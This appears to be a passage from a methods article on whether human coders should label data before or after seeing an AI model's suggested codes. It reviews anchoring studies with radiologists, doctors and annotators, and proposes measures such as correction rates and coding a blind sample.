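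### What the log can measure

Psychologists call this design a judge-advisor system. Tsuchiya and Baba used it in their experiment with several AI advisers, and also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. Asking about confidence can reveal influence that doesn't show in the answers. In the model of AI-assisted decisions in *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024), a person who trusts the AI can become more confident in an answer because the AI agrees with it.

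If the right answers are available, the log also shows whether the changes were improvements. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, had five junior specialists diagnose 82 difficult hormone disorders, then reconsider each case with an AI's diagnosis in view. They calculated two rates:

correction rate = wrong first answers changed to right ones / all wrong first answers

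misleading rate = right first answers changed to wrong ones / all right first answers

The doctors' correction rates ranged from 35% to 47%, and all five gained more than they lost.

Both rates depend on how often the model's codes could have helped or misled the coder. In an invented example, Ana codes 100 passages for which the team has an answer key, and then sees the model's codes.

| Before Ana sees the model's codes | Passages | What she changes afterwards |
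|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | nothing |
| Ana wrong, model right | 15 | 9 to the right code |
| Ana right, model wrong | 10 | 2 to the model's wrong code |
| Both wrong | 10 | nothing |

Her accuracy rises from 75% to 82%. The correction rate is 9/25, or 36%, and the misleading rate is 2/75, or about 3%. The misleading rate understates how readily she accepts bad suggestions, because the model's label differed from her correct one on only 10 of those 75 items. She switched on 2 of those 10, or 20%. A team that wants to know how she treats suggestions should divide by the number of disagreements, as the switch fraction does.

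If there is no answer key, the adjudicator's decisions have to serve as one. The adjudicator should also receive some passages that Ana and the model coded the same way, in case both chose the same wrong code.

The codes a coder assigns before seeing the model's labels are useful even if the coder then defers to the model on everything. The team can use them to calculate inter-coder agreement, score the model and correct its totals. Codes that people produce by reviewing the model's suggestions don't work properly for any of these.

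### What annotation projects did

*WhoSaidIt*, from the language-learning company Duolingo, used this order because earlier experiments had found anchoring. One annotator per language labelled the texts without seeing any model output. A senior expert then checked a random selection, along with some of the cases where the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

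The project also shows why a team would want to look at the model's labels. The model found some of the labels that people had missed in the company's earlier routine annotation, where recall was often only about 0.5. Recall was low partly because the reference labels followed newer guidelines, which extended *adult* to cover professional, financial and civic responsibilities. An annotator who had correctly left *adult* off a sentence about a mortgage under the old guidelines could later appear to have missed it.

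Even annotators who never saw a suggested label weren't fully independent of a model, because experts had written the new guidelines with the help of GPT-4o's summaries of sample texts. The project also didn't compare coding first with seeing the suggestions first, so its results don't show how much anchoring the code-first order prevented.

Langner and colleagues tried both showing and hiding the model's labels in their study of emotions in Polish texts. When they hid the labels, agreement dropped slightly and the work took 50% longer. This looks like evidence that the labels had saved time without influencing the annotators much.

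But the same two people did the blind round second, after reviewing the model's yes-or-no answers on 24 labels for each of 40 texts (960 answers in all). The researchers had given them no definitions of the labels, so the model's answers were the best available guide to what counted as *inspiring* or *embarrassing*. The annotators could have kept applying what they learned from those answers in the blind round, which would have kept agreement high even if the suggestions had a strong effect.

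The researchers don't say whether the blind round used the same texts. If it did, the annotators may have remembered some of the answers, which would also have kept agreement high and made the work faster. If it used new texts, these may have been easier or harder. Either way, the small drop in agreement can't rule out anchoring. The extra time is more convincing, since practice should have made the second round quicker, but it includes only the time taken to label from scratch, not the later step of comparing answers with the model's.

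If a coder has already seen the model's labels, the team can at least disclose it, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* does. The first coder saw the model's results before applying the final codebook, but after reading all 1,500 survey answers and creating codes for 400 of them. She reported that the results made her more sensitive to one code, *Obedient*, and that she noticed no other systematic influence.

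Readers know from the disclosure which count to treat with caution. The first coder applied *Obedient* to only 85 answers, so a few dozen doubtful ones would change the result considerably. The second coder's independent sample is too small to resolve the doubt, because it covered a tenth of the answers, and the first coder probably used *Obedient* only eight or nine times in that tenth.

### Experiments on who goes first

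No one seems to have randomly assigned people coding interviews to see a model's labels either before or after doing their own coding. The closest experiment involved X-rays of dogs. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to decide which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 images. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The researchers balanced the groups for experience.

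| | AI shown immediately | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings reported, of those the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

The accuracy figures cover only the findings that the researchers expected radiologists to disagree on least. The difference in the first row is small partly because most of the 33 findings are absent in any given dog, and everyone easily agrees on many of those absences.

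The software put a red triangle beside a finding when the AI was at least 60% confident in it. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be about equally plausible, so a jump in the reporting rate there is probably an effect of the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who answered before seeing it, the figures were 25% and 40%. The jump was nearly twice as large in the first group, which is good evidence that the order affected how strongly the AI's label influenced the radiologists.

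Answering first seems to have worked largely because people then ignored the AI. Those who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of the answers where they disagreed with the AI. Since the AI alone was more accurate than either group (94%, against 91% and 90%), they would have done better to change more of those answers.

Experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off. Delaying an AI's advice and showing it selectively made people rely less on wrong advice, but also disregard right advice more often. Because the experiments combined these two changes, the delay may not account for the whole effect. Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments with lay people, which had mixed results. One found less reliance on wrong advice, another found only marginal gains in accuracy, and a third found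 no difference.

Everett and colleagues ran the largest of the medical experiments, with 70 doctors. Doctors scored 85% on written cases when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI's analysis first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by about 9 points. The AI alone scored higher than doctors without it, so moving toward its answers would have helped them on average.

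In the study by Huang and colleagues, the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's output ended up closer to the AI. Their final diagnoses correlated with its diagnoses at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for three other junior specialists who had the output from the start. The comparison is weak because the researchers don't report assigning doctors to the groups at random. The result is still plausible, since the first group looked at each case a second time with only the AI's opinion added. Recording an answer first keeps the AI from influencing that answer, but the final answer can still change a lot.

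### Would coders react in the same way?

The X-ray task is structured like coding with a long codebook, where the coder decides which of many codes apply to each passage. It also had some of the same ambiguity, since the answer key was a majority vote among 10 to 13 radiologists who often disagreed (kappa = 0.44). On the findings that the researchers expected to divide radiologists most, people reported 73% of those the AI flagged when they saw its answers immediately and 64% when they answered first. On the other findings, the gap was close to zero. The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing the main results, but it suggests that the order would matter most for codes that need interpretation.

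The accuracy results transfer less well to interview coding. In the medical studies, the AI was more accurate than most of the people it advised, so following it usually improved their accuracy. In interview coding, a model may do better than the human coders on some codes but not on others.

Coding first may matter even more when people are making up the codes. A coder who has drafted her own list of topics can still add to it from the model's, but she can't draft one independently after seeing the model's.

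### Getting past the first answer

The radiologists may have been reluctant to revise because they were committed to an answer they had already given, or because they were anchored on their own work. But the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues were much more willing to revise their answers. After seeing the AI's opinion, they improved their diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

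The way the software presented disagreements may explain part of the difference. The doctors usually got a table comparing their diagnoses with the AI's, with a critique of each, and had to revise or confirm their answers. The radiologists had to look for disagreements among 33 findings and could simply move on. A coding tool could likewise list only the passages where the coder and the model disagree and require a decision on each. The adjudicator also helps, since someone who didn't write either code has no first answer to defend.

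Answering first can take longer, but the extra time varies. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, doctors who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, on top of about ten and a half minutes, and the difference was not statistically significant. It rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies in which radiologists read scans faster when the software's marks were visible from the start, and performed only minimally worse. People may also like the procedure less. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites earlier research which found that making people think before they see an AI's advice can lower their trust in it.

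### Coding only a sample blind

A project that doesn't have time to code every passage before seeing the model's labels can do so for a random sample. Suppose reviewing a suggestion takes one minute and coding from scratch takes a minute and a half, roughly the ratio Langner and colleagues found. Reviewing 2,000 passages takes 2,000 minutes, and coding them all from scratch takes 3,000. Coding 200 from scratch and reviewing the other 1,800 takes 2,100 minutes, only 5% more than reviewing everything.

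That sample is large enough to detect a strong overall pull toward the model's labels. If Ana matches the model on 60% of the 200 passages she codes blind, the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 67%. If she then matches it on 80% of the passages she reviews, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But a code that applies to 2% of passages would appear only about four times in the sample, so rare codes need a larger sample or extra passages chosen because they might contain the code.

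Ideally, the same person should code the blind sample and review the model's labels. If a colleague codes the blind sample, as in the study of what people want from AI, differences between the two sets of labels may only mean that the two people read the codebook differently. Ana should code at least part of the sample before she sees any suggestions. Hiding the suggestions on a few random passages later would show whether her judgement is drifting, although by then she will know how the model tends to label.

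If Ana's reviewed codes are much closer to the model's than her blind codes are, the team still needs to check whether the model improved them. The team can give the adjudicator the passages she coded blind on which she and the model disagreed, with the source of each code hidden. If the adjudicator mostly prefers the model's codes, reviewing suggestions is probably doing more good than harm. If the adjudicator mostly prefers Ana's, the team should code the rest from scratch, or at least the passages that involve the disputed codes.
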